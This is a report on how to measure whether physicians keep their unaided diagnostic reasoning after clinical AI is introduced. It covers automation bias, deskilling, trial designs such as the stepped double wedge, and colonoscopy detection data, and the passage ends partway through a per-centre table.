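# Measuring whether physicians can still reason without AI after clinical AI is deployed

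## What accuracy, time saved and adoption leave out

Clinical AI is software that does part of the work of examining, diagnosing, treating or documenting a patient, usually under a physician who reviews the output and is responsible for the result. Hospitals tend to judge it by how often its output is correct, how much time it saves and how many clinicians use it. These figures don't measure whether the same physicians could still reach a sound decision without the software, notice a wrong output or explain what they approved. Researchers have only recently begun to measure those abilities, and there are few studies.

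### What clinical AI does and who uses it

In breast screening, AI software examines mammograms alongside radiologists. During colonoscopy, it analyses the video and flags possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI scribes draft notes from consulting-room conversations, and similar tools summarise charts or draft replies to patients' messages. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, also suggest diagnoses and answer typed clinical questions.

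The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share of physicians using AI at 81%, but that figure includes the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered, and the survey's chart labels it "awareness or use". Much of the use is paperwork and reading. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% two years earlier. AI produced discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes for 30% of physicians, while only 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

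In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a much larger count in *JAMA*, covering OpenEvidence, a platform where clinicians type a medical question and get an AI-written answer with citations. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *When the answer will be there* (2026), by the researcher Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic, adds that 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent about 271 million questions. Relative to their share of the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most. The share of questions about medicine the clinician does not practise ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and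 the data cover only use, so they don't show whether the answers were right or whether any patient did better.

Even accuracy, the most familiar measure, is poorly suited to this pattern of use. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of the questions, while about a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that most evaluations of such tools rely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. A high exam score does not establish how well a tool answers the questions clinicians actually ask, which are often about fields they do not know well.

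### Clinical reasoning and how it can weaken

Clinical reasoning is how a clinician draws out the patient's story, interprets physical and laboratory findings, ranks competing diagnoses and plans treatment under uncertainty. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of how AI affects physicians' diagnostic performance, uses roughly this definition. Experienced clinicians do much of this work by recognition. They rely on illness scripts, which are compact mental summaries of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and how it shows, and they alternate between quickly matching patients to these scripts and checking more slowly and deliberately.

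Unaided reasoning is a clinician's ability to diagnose, decide and justify decisions without AI output. Assisted performance is the quality of a clinician's decisions when they can see that output. A hospital may see assisted performance rise for years without learning whether unaided reasoning has improved, stayed the same or declined.

AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing ones that software has drafted. One worry about this change is deskilling, the loss of an ability the clinician once had, caused by working with AI. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses confidence or proficiency in reading scans without the algorithm. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a possible real case from Poland, where endoscopists found fewer adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI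 after AI entered routine use.

Never-skilling happens when a trainee doesn't acquire an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it. In an interview with the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), one speaker wanted trainees to learn to write notes before they are given an AI scribe, and to form their own differential diagnosis (the ranked list of possible explanations for a patient's illness) before they see the AI's.

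Automation bias occurs when people accept a machine's output even though their own reasoning or the available evidence should have led them to reject it. According to AHRQ, it is most likely under time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that lead hospitals to buy the software.

Automation bias, deskilling and failure to learn a skill in the first place can occur separately, so a test for one may miss another. A senior radiologist whose skills are intact may accept a wrong AI output at the end of a long shift, which is automation bias without deskilling. A resident who never learned to read the scan without AI has no such skill to lose, so comparing that resident's scores before and after the AI arrived would show no decline.

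In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. On a five-point scale, 70% rated their concern about current students and residents at four or five, while 28% rated their concern about themselves that high. Early-career physicians were more worried about their own skills (35%) than those with over thirty years in practice (21%). Lenharo cites another US survey, from June 2026, in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Trainees may really be at greater risk, or physicians may judge themselves kindly. Opinion surveys are not enough to tell which, and a physician whose skills have slipped may not notice.

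### Two doctors with nearly the same score

The usual metrics can fail to show whether physicians can still reason without AI, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 cases. Doctor A accepts every answer, while Doctor B reviews each one, keeping 98% of the correct answers and correcting 40% of the wrong ones.

| Invented example, per 1,000 cases | Doctor A | Doctor B |
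|---|---|---|
| Correct AI outputs kept (of 950) | 950 | 931 |
| Wrong AI outputs repaired (of 50) | 0 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 950 | 951 |
| Correct decisions without the AI | 600 | 800 |

Doctor B changes 19 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 20 wrong ones, for a net gain of one case. Chance alone would move a score near 950 by about seven cases either way, so accuracy can't distinguish the two doctors. Doctor A is probably faster, because signing off an answer takes less time than reasoning through the case. If the hospital measures adoption as the share of outputs a doctor accepts unchanged, Doctor A also scores higher, at 100% compared with at most 96.1% for Doctor B. A manager who saw only these figures might ask Doctor B to work more like Doctor A.

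The near-tie depends on how good the AI is. Write $a$ for the share of AI outputs that are correct, $k$ for the share of correct outputs the doctor keeps and $r$ for the share of wrong outputs the doctor repairs. The doctor's assisted score is then

$$S = ak + (1-a)r.$$

Doctor A has $k = 1$ and $r = 0$, so A's score equals the AI's accuracy, $a$. Doctor B has $k = 0.98$ and $r = 0.4$, and the two doctors score the same when $a$ is about 0.952. If the AI's accuracy falls to 80%, perhaps because the hospital has begun to see a different kind of patient, A drops to 800 correct decisions in 1,000 and B only to 864. If the AI goes down, B leads by 200. At 99% accuracy, A leads by about 16, and patients would be better off with A as long as the AI remains that accurate and available.

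The formula treats $k$ and $r$ as fixed traits of the doctor, but they probably change. AHRQ also describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable. Doctor B's 40% might fall over a long run of correct outputs, and the overall score would barely change because wrong outputs are so rare. The hospital's approval logs contain some evidence of the difference between the two doctors, but a raw count of accepted outputs is a poor measure of judgment.

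A drop in the AI's accuracy is also plausible. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that an outside team then examined 38,455 hospitalizations and found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The model had been a success by the measure of adoption. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and had no view of its overall performance.

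Time saved also doesn't measure how much clinicians remember about their patients. Rotenstein and colleagues studied AI scribes among 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21% of the clinicians had adopted a scribe, and that adoption was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record and 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation. These figures are useful, but people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, and AHRQ suggests that clinicians who leave the note to a scribe may recall less about the patient.

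### When the model is better than its user

A good model does not guarantee good decisions, so measuring the model is not enough. The standard evidence for this is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. They randomised 50 attending and resident physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine to work through complex written cases, either with conventional reference sources alone or with those sources plus GPT-4, then a leading LLM. Raters who did not know each physician's group scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning.

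Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Sánchez reports the trial's adjusted difference as 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little from access to it. Goh and colleagues suggested that participants may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

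GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 92% figure is mainly of historical interest. Models have kept improving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) cites a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed physicians in emergency triage, choice of tests and case management. But a stronger model does not by itself close the gap that Goh and colleagues found, because that gap was between the model's performance and that of the physicians using it.

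A later randomised trial, by Qazi and colleagues, tested how bad AI advice affects physicians' reasoning. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course in AI, and about 70% in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that physicians with access to error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors the researchers had planted in three of six cases. The trial shows that the quality of the advice affected the physicians' reasoning even after training, but because no group worked without AI, it cannot show whether good advice was better than none.

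AI has a better record in image reading. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI does better here because its output is easier to check. A physician can easily look at a spot that software flags on an image, but checking a diagnosis that an LLM proposes in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. If that is right, physicians need unaided reasoning to use the AI well, especially for open-ended problems. Nobody has tested the idea directly. The user's experience may matter too. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the researcher Orson Xu as saying that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

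Some health leaders doubt that lost skills will matter much. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told Tanner that people once feared surgeons trained on laparoscopic and robotic methods would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He said that fifteen or twenty years later, the technology handles many of those complications without open surgery. This precedent is fair when the new tool can also handle the complications, but weaker when a physician must step in. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites the Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy, which holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. A physician who cannot judge the AI's output can still be blamed for it, but can do very little to protect the patient.

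### Three abilities that an evaluation could test

Proposals for measuring what the usual metrics miss often focus on three abilities: noticing advice that is wrong or conflicts with other evidence, explaining a decision, and solving an unfamiliar problem alone. Several writers have each proposed part of this set, but it has no single known source.

Sánchez's review comes close. It calls for measuring clinicians directly, both with and without AI, and suggests monitoring how often they disagree with the software, periodically auditing their unassisted performance, and recording why they accept or reject the software's advice. However, the audits would cover ordinary work, and the review does not call for unfamiliar cases. Bihorac's essay on OpenEvidence does go beyond familiar cases. It proposes studying questions outside clinicians' own specialty, where help is most valuable and a wrong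 answer is hardest to recognise. It also proposes tracking residents' unaided performance throughout training and counting how often clinicians verify an answer, but it does not propose assessing their explanations.

Alahdab and colleagues, quoted in ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors’ critical thinking, study finds*, advise students to attempt a task before turning to AI. Students would then hand in their exchanges with the AI and explain why they accepted or rejected its suggestions and how they verified them. They would also test themselves regularly without AI to check whether they can still reason on their own. Sullivan (2026), in *The real test of an AI tutor*, judges a tutor by what learners can do once it is gone.

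An evaluation needs separate tests for these abilities because a clinician may have one without the others. In the invented example, Doctor B solves 80% of cases alone but corrects only 40% of the AI's errors. Neither number measures whether B could defend a decision to a colleague.

How much weight the call for direct measurement deserves depends partly on the review behind it. Sánchez worked alone, chose the studies by judgment and kept no log of those left out. The review found only one study of how physicians perform without AI after routine exposure to it, and most of the evidence of harm came from small or weakly controlled studies. Sánchez replies that researchers usually size trials to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm, so weak evidence of harm does not prove that AI is safe. That is a good reason to measure unassisted performance, but Sánchez acknowledges that nobody yet knows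 how often a hospital should audit it, how small a decline an audit could detect, or how far a changing mix of patients would distort the result.

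## Defining skill loss as an effect that a trial can estimate

Suppose an audit finds that a hospital's physicians reach the right decision in 74% of cases with the AI switched off. This figure alone doesn't show whether they have lost skill. They may have scored 74% before the AI arrived, or their patients may have become harder to diagnose. It is better to compare the figure with the score the same physicians would have now if they had never used the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines skill loss by that comparison and proposes a trial that can estimate it.

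### Four effects of using the AI

Statisticians call the results that would follow from different treatments, including treatments that never happened, potential outcomes. A physician seeing the fortieth patient of a trial may have had the AI for all 39 earlier patients or for none, and may or may not have it for this one. Each history could lead to a different decision, and so to a different result for the patient. Only one history happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single physician. A trial instead assigns histories at random to many physicians and compares the groups' averages.

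Let $t$ number each physician's decisions during the trial, and let $\bar Y_t$ be the average outcome of decision $t$, such as the share of correct diagnoses. In the brackets after $\bar Y_t$, the bold number indicates whether the AI was always on ($\mathbf{1}$) or always off ($\mathbf{0}$) for all earlier decisions, and the plain number indicates whether it is on ($1$) or off ($0$) for the current one.

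Suppose physicians who have never had the AI are right in 80% of cases, physicians using it for the first time in 88%, regular users in 85%, and regular users who have just lost access to it in 74%.

| Effect | Formula | Comparison | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $\tau_t = \bar Y_t(\mathbf{1},1) - \bar Y_t(\mathbf{0},0)$ | Always assisted against never assisted | 85 − 80 = +5 |
| Immediate | $\delta_t = \bar Y_t(\mathbf{0},1) - \bar Y_t(\mathbf{0},0)$ | Assisted for the first time against never assisted | 88 − 80 = +8 |
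| Habituation | $\Delta_t = \bar Y_t(\mathbf{1},1) - \bar Y_t(\mathbf{0},1)$ | Always assisted against assisted for the first time | 85 − 88 = −3 |
| Skilling | $\lambda_t = \bar Y_t(\mathbf{1},0) - \bar Y_t(\mathbf{0},0)$ | AI removed at $t$ against never assisted | 74 − 80 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the first-time score $\bar Y_t(\mathbf{0},1)$ cancels when you add them:

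$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t, \qquad 5 = 8 + (-3).$$

This sum excludes the skilling effect. An ordinary trial, in which some physicians always have the AI and the others never do, would show a 5-point benefit but would not detect that the benefit fades or that physicians lose skill.

The hospital would notice the skill loss when the AI failed. Accuracy would then fall by 11 points, from 85% to 74%, even though the AI had raised it by only 5 points. If these scores stayed fixed, the physicians would still make more correct decisions than if they had never had the AI, as long as it was available for more than about 55% of cases. The loss would matter more if the AI's accuracy dropped or the physicians' skills kept declining.

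Wang and Baiocchi argue that the signs of the immediate and habituation effects can also help a hospital choose a remedy. If the AI does harm at first and then helps, physicians probably need either a simpler interface or practice with the AI before they use it on patients. If it helps at first and the benefit then fades, as in the example, physicians may be accepting too many of its recommendations or ignoring too many. The numbers are the same either way, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing physicians to find out which is happening.

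A benefit can also fade for reasons unrelated to habit. At the first decision nobody has had time to get used to the AI, so $\Delta_1 = 0$, and the change in the global effect since then is

$$\tau_t - \tau_1 = (\delta_t - \delta_1) + \Delta_t.$$

Suppose the AI's benefit was 8 points when the trial began and is 5 now. If physicians who get it for the first time today still gain 8 points, repeated use explains the whole decline. If they gain only 5, something else caused the decline, perhaps a different mix of patients or physicians having become more experienced.

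### The stepped double wedge design

To estimate all four effects, a trial needs physicians with each kind of history at the same time. In a stepped wedge trial, a design already familiar in many hospitals, different groups start a treatment on different dates. Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, developed a version for treatments whose effect wears off, such as promotional mail that people learn to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that lose the treatment on different dates, one group that always has it, and one that never does. They call this design a stepped double wedge.

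With five time points there are ten schedules: always on, never on, four start dates and four removal dates. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for group sizes. With 100 physicians, about 15 would be never on, 12 always on, 10 to 12 on each start date and 7 to 9 on each removal date. At the fourth time point, the trial would use these groups as follows.

| Status at time 4 | Groups | Physicians (rounded) |
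|---|---|---|
| AI on for every decision so far | Always on; removal at time 5 | 21 |
| AI off for every decision so far | Never on; start at time 5 | 27 |
| First decision with the AI | Start at time 4 | 11 |
| First decision after losing it | Removal at time 4 | 8 |
| Not used in the estimates | Start or removal at time 2 or 3 | 34 |

Each effect is one group average minus another. For example, the skilling effect at time 4 is the average for the 8 physicians who have just lost the AI minus the average for the 27 who have never had it. Physicians due to start or lose the AI at time 5 can be in the comparison groups until then.

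This works only if a physician's future schedule of AI access doesn't affect current decisions. A physician who knew that the AI would be removed next month might start practising without it, so the trial should keep the dates secret from physicians.

The allocation is "minimax", meaning that it minimises the worst-case total of the expected squared errors across all four effects and every time point from the second onward. The average for never-assisted physicians enters three of the four estimates, so the formula assigns more physicians to that group. The average for physicians who have just lost the AI enters only one, so the removal groups are the smallest. This makes the skilling effect the least precise of the four estimates if outcomes vary equally in all groups. A hospital worried mainly about skill loss should probably put more physicians in the removal groups than the formula does.

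The design also needs many physicians. In an ordinary parallel trial, every physician contributes to the estimate of the global effect. In the double wedge with 100 physicians and five time points, 83% contribute at time 2 and only 27% at time 5.

The skilling estimate at time 5 compares about 9 physicians with 15. If each made one decision at that point, chance would move the estimate by about 18 points either way, three times the 6-point loss in the invented example. Making each time point a block of 50 cases would shrink this margin to about 3.3 points, if physicians' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 5 points. But longer blocks also make it less clear what the estimate measures, because by the fiftieth case a physician is no longer new to the AI, and one who has lost access to it may have regained some skill.

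A hospital that wanted the skilling effect at only one date could use a simpler trial. It could give the AI to a randomly chosen half of its physicians, withhold it from the rest, and then test everyone without it. With the same assumptions and 100 physicians, the margin would be about 1.6 points. This AI-off test would not show when the loss began, or how physicians using the AI for the first time on that date would have performed.

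Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran an experiment of this kind with people solving fraction problems. One group had AI help for only the first 12 problems, and the other had none. On the remaining problems, the group that had used AI solved fewer and skipped more. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that Liu and colleagues' trials had 1,222 participants in total and found a drop in unaided performance of about 0.42 standard deviations.

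Liu and colleagues also describe a flaw in their screening that a hospital could easily repeat. They excluded participants who could not solve basic fractions, but participants with the AI could pass that check by submitting its answers. More weak solvers may therefore have stayed in the AI group, which would exaggerate the estimated skill loss. A trial with physicians should test their unaided skill before anyone gets the AI.

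### Why randomising each case gives a biased answer

Many trials randomise cases so that they don't need large groups of physicians. Each physician sees the software's output for some patients but not for others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an example from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. One judge saw a computer-generated risk score for defendants with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones.

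This design assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect a judge's decision in the next. Raji and Liu give several reasons to doubt that. A judge who sees the score only half the time may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently. People may also follow a tool more as they see it more often, respond less after too many high-risk warnings, or lose trust in it after watching it make mistakes. With any of these responses, the measured effect depends on how the trial is set up as well as on how good the tool is.

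Physicians in such a trial never get fully used to the AI, but after the first few cases they are no longer new to it. The trial therefore doesn't show how physicians would perform without the AI if they had never used it, or with the AI if they used it regularly. This makes the difference between cases with the AI on and cases with it off a poor estimate of what would happen if the hospital switched the AI on for everyone.

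Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for a simple model of growing automation bias, in which physicians agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. Let $p$ be the share of cases with the AI on, $a$ the share of its outputs that are correct, and $\beta$ the increase in the chance of agreeing with it that comes from having used it all along. In a long trial, the estimate of the global effect is wrong by

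$$-(1-p)(2a-1)\beta.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the trial understates the AI's benefit by 8 percentage points. In this model, physicians are right more often when they agree more often with an accurate AI, and those who see it in only half of their cases agree with it less often than full-time users do. If physicians instead trust the AI less after seeing its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit, because those with half the exposure have seen fewer mistakes. The result would be hard to correct afterwards without knowing whether physicians had come to agree with the AI more or less often.

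These calculations assume the skilling effect is zero. If physicians do lose skill, randomising by case could make the AI look better than it is. In the earlier invented example, suppose half-time exposure moves physicians halfway to the scores of regular users. They would be right in 86.5% of cases with the AI and 77% without it, so the trial would show a benefit of 9.5 points, when the true global effect is 5. The AI's apparent benefit would grow as these physicians lost more unaided skill.

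Wang and Baiocchi's review suggests that researchers seldom check for changes like these. They used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to find 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, 149 of them in medicine. In every trial some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after its removal. That share is approximate because Elicit screened the papers and extracted the data. One of the two researchers then checked the extracted data and changed the answer on this point for 36 trials.

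Another 65 of the trials used a crossover design, in which each person works for a time with the algorithm and for a time without it. These trials include people who have just stopped using the algorithm, but in the usual two-period version the other group starts using it at the same time, so there is no never-assisted group to compare them with.

The double wedge removes the bias but gives noisier estimates, so it is not always better for measuring the global effect. In simulations of growing automation bias, its total error was lower than that of case-by-case randomisation only above about 175 physicians when $\beta$ was 0.2, and above about 3,678 when $\beta$ was 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. At that size, case-by-case randomisation will often come closer to the true global effect despite its bias, but it offers no straightforward way to estimate the skilling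 effect.

### What silent deployment adds

When physicians work without the AI, researchers can still learn what it would have recommended by deploying it silently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines silent deployment as running the software on current cases and storing its output without showing it to anyone making decisions. Hospitals mainly use this to check a model before launch, for example how accurate it is on their own patients, whether it does worse for some groups and how many alerts it would send. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical evaluation.

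In a double wedge trial, silent deployment would give researchers the AI's recommendation for every case that a physician handled alone. They could then check whether the AI's accuracy had changed during the trial and how often physicians would have agreed with it anyway. They could also identify cases in which an unaided physician was right and the AI was wrong.

When a physician disagrees with the AI's stored output, either may be wrong, so someone has to establish the right answer independently before counting the disagreement against either side. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human reviewers extracted hospital quality measures from records, and the humans were wrong in nearly half of the disagreements. Silent deployment also can't show how the AI affects physicians, because they never see its output.

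### Where the method stops fitting

Wang and Baiocchi developed their method for an algorithm that stays the same throughout the trial and gives one definite recommendation per case, such as whether to order a test. If the vendor updates the software halfway through, physicians who start at time 2 and those who start at time 5 are using different products. A change in the immediate effect might then come from the update.

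Large language models fit even less well, because their output is free text that depends on what the physician types, and some adapt to the user over time. Physicians also choose when to ask. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, not all physicians consulted the model, so "assisted" can only mean that the AI was available. Researchers could still compare the four histories using scores for the quality of a diagnosis or plan. Silent deployment would be harder, because a chatbot gives no answer until someone types a question, whereas a hospital can store a draft note that software produces automatically.

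The method also assumes that one physician's use of the AI doesn't affect another's decisions. But physicians in the same department discuss cases, warn each other about bad alerts, and share a limited number of beds. If the AI leads one physician to send more patients to intensive care, there may be no bed left for a colleague's patient. Where this is a problem, Wang and Baiocchi suggest putting all physicians in a department or hospital on the same schedule. With five time points, filling the ten schedules would take at least ten sites, and having only one site per schedule would make it hard to separate the effect of the AI from differences between sites.

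The skilling effect is also narrower than the everyday idea of lost skill. It concerns a physician's first decision after losing the AI, when the physician may only be disoriented by the missing display and might recover within days. In the double wedge, physicians who lose the AI continue without it, so their later cases could show whether they recover, but the paper's four estimators don't use those cases. A six-month trial also can't establish the effect of ten years of use, and the paper doesn't try to estimate very long-run effects, which would require strong assumptions or extremely large datasets.

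### When everyone has already used AI

Estimating three of the four effects requires physicians who have never had the AI. Such physicians are becoming scarce. By the AMA's broadest count, 81% of physicians used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Without a group that has never had the AI, researchers have to use weaker comparisons. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, compared unaided detection before and after AI arrived, so it gives only an imperfect estimate of the skilling effect.

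Reluctance to work without AI has already affected a trial of software developers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, paid 57 experienced developers to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI. More developers declined to take part than in its earlier study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. It concluded that the data provided only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up.

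METR considered having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, as the double wedge does for its always-on and never-on groups. That would stop participants from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make the selection of participants worse and reduce statistical power. METR's other ideas include shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and a fixed set of tasks. A skills trial would also understate the loss if the physicians who had lost the most skill were the most likely to drop out when they lost access to the AI.

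Randomising physicians who already use AI doesn't recreate a never-exposed group either. Suppose years of use have lowered everyone's unaided score from 80% to 74%. A trial takes the AI away from half of them, and their score recovers to 78% by the end. The other half keep using the AI and still score 74% when tested without it. The 4-point difference is the effect of continuing to use AI instead of stopping, which is smaller than the 6-point loss compared with never having used it.

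The problem is less severe for a new tool. An endoscopist who dictates notes to an AI scribe may never have used software that flags adenomas. If so, they can still serve as an unexposed comparison for that software. The best time to form the comparison group is before the hospital switches the tool on, when it can choose at random who gets access first. Physicians still waiting for access serve as the comparison until the last of them gets it. They may also consult other AI on their phones, so investigators need to ask about that.

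### Trainees have no earlier skill to compare

A before-and-after test is a poor way to detect never-skilling, because a trainee may improve while learning less than they would have without the AI. Fan writes $K_0$ for a person's initial unaided ability, $K_1$ for their unaided ability after a period of use, and $\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$ for the change. In an invented example, residents begin at 50%. After a year, those who trained with the AI score 65% without it, and those who trained without it score 75%. The first group's $\Delta K$ is +15 points, but the skilling effect, which compares the two groups, is −10 points.

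The skilling effect compares two groups on the same date, so it can reveal this shortfall without an earlier score, but it can't distinguish never-skilling from deskilling. Wang and Baiocchi take a negative skilling effect as a sign of deskilling, but the figure would also be −10 if experienced physicians' scores had fallen from 75% to 65% while their colleagues' scores stayed at 75%. To tell whether physicians lost an ability or never gained it, a trial needs both a starting score and a never-assisted group.

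*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes the possibility of mis-skilling, in which people learn to do something wrongly by picking up the AI's errors. An average score would not distinguish this from knowing less. Researchers could look for it by checking whether the unaided mistakes of trainees who used the AI match the errors in its stored output more often than the mistakes of trainees who never used it.

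Experiments with learners outside medicine show that the skilling effect can be positive or negative. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on maths practice but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, and the trial detected no loss on the exam. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, those with access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. Results for one tool may therefore be little help in predicting the effect of another, even when both use the same model.

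Experienced physicians can be learners too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may have a weak illness script, or none, for a particular presentation. The same physician could lose an old skill in one field and fail to gain a new one in another, and an average over all their cases could hide both.

For trainees, the comparison group may have to come from how hospitals introduce AI into training. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence, and monitoring their skills over time. If residency programmes adopted such a rule on randomly chosen dates, researchers could compare residents who had used the AI with residents at the same stage who had not yet used it. The study would have to begin before the tool became a normal part of training everywhere.

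## Withdrawing the AI in real practice

The most direct way to test whether physicians have lost skill is to switch off the AI and count what they find in real patients. Researchers have done this mostly in colonoscopy, usually without a comparison group that never had the AI, and their results conflict.

### Why colonoscopy came first

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The usual measure of how well they do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Hospitals track the rate because endoscopists with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer.

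Computer-aided detection, the AI software used in colonoscopy, draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the bowel that may be an adenoma. It can only mark what the camera shows, so it can't find a polyp behind a fold if the endoscopist never looks there.

In trials, the software usually raises the adenoma detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Results in routine practice are weaker. A three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found a rate of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the software. The extra adenomas also tend to be very small. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at centres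 that already had high detection rates. The software did not significantly raise the rate there, and most of the additional growths were diminutive.

Colonoscopy suits an AI-off test because clinics perform many procedures, pathologists confirm what the endoscopist removed, and staff can switch the software off without changing the rest of the equipment. A radiologist's missed cancer, by contrast, may come to light only years later. Endoscopists also miss growths that nobody counts, but if the patients stay similar, a falling detection rate means they are missing more.

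### The fall in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres taking part in a trial of AI software. The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

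Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for 27.6 years on average. In 795 procedures before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 patients (28.4%). In 648 unaided procedures afterwards, they found at least one in 145 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' sex, age and alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before the AI (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

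On days when the AI was on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). That is about 3 percentage points higher than on AI-off days in the same months, but about 3 points lower than before they had any AI. Neither difference is statistically significant. If both are real, though, a trial that compared only AI-on days with AI-off days would have shown a benefit from the software even though detection had fallen overall since the AI was introduced.

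Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the unaided arms of earlier trials may have looked poor because the endoscopists were already used to the AI. Zhou replies that one would first have to check, trial by trial, whether those endoscopists had used the software at all.

The fall was very uneven. The paper's counts give these rates for each centre:

| Centre | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI arrived | Change in points |
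|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

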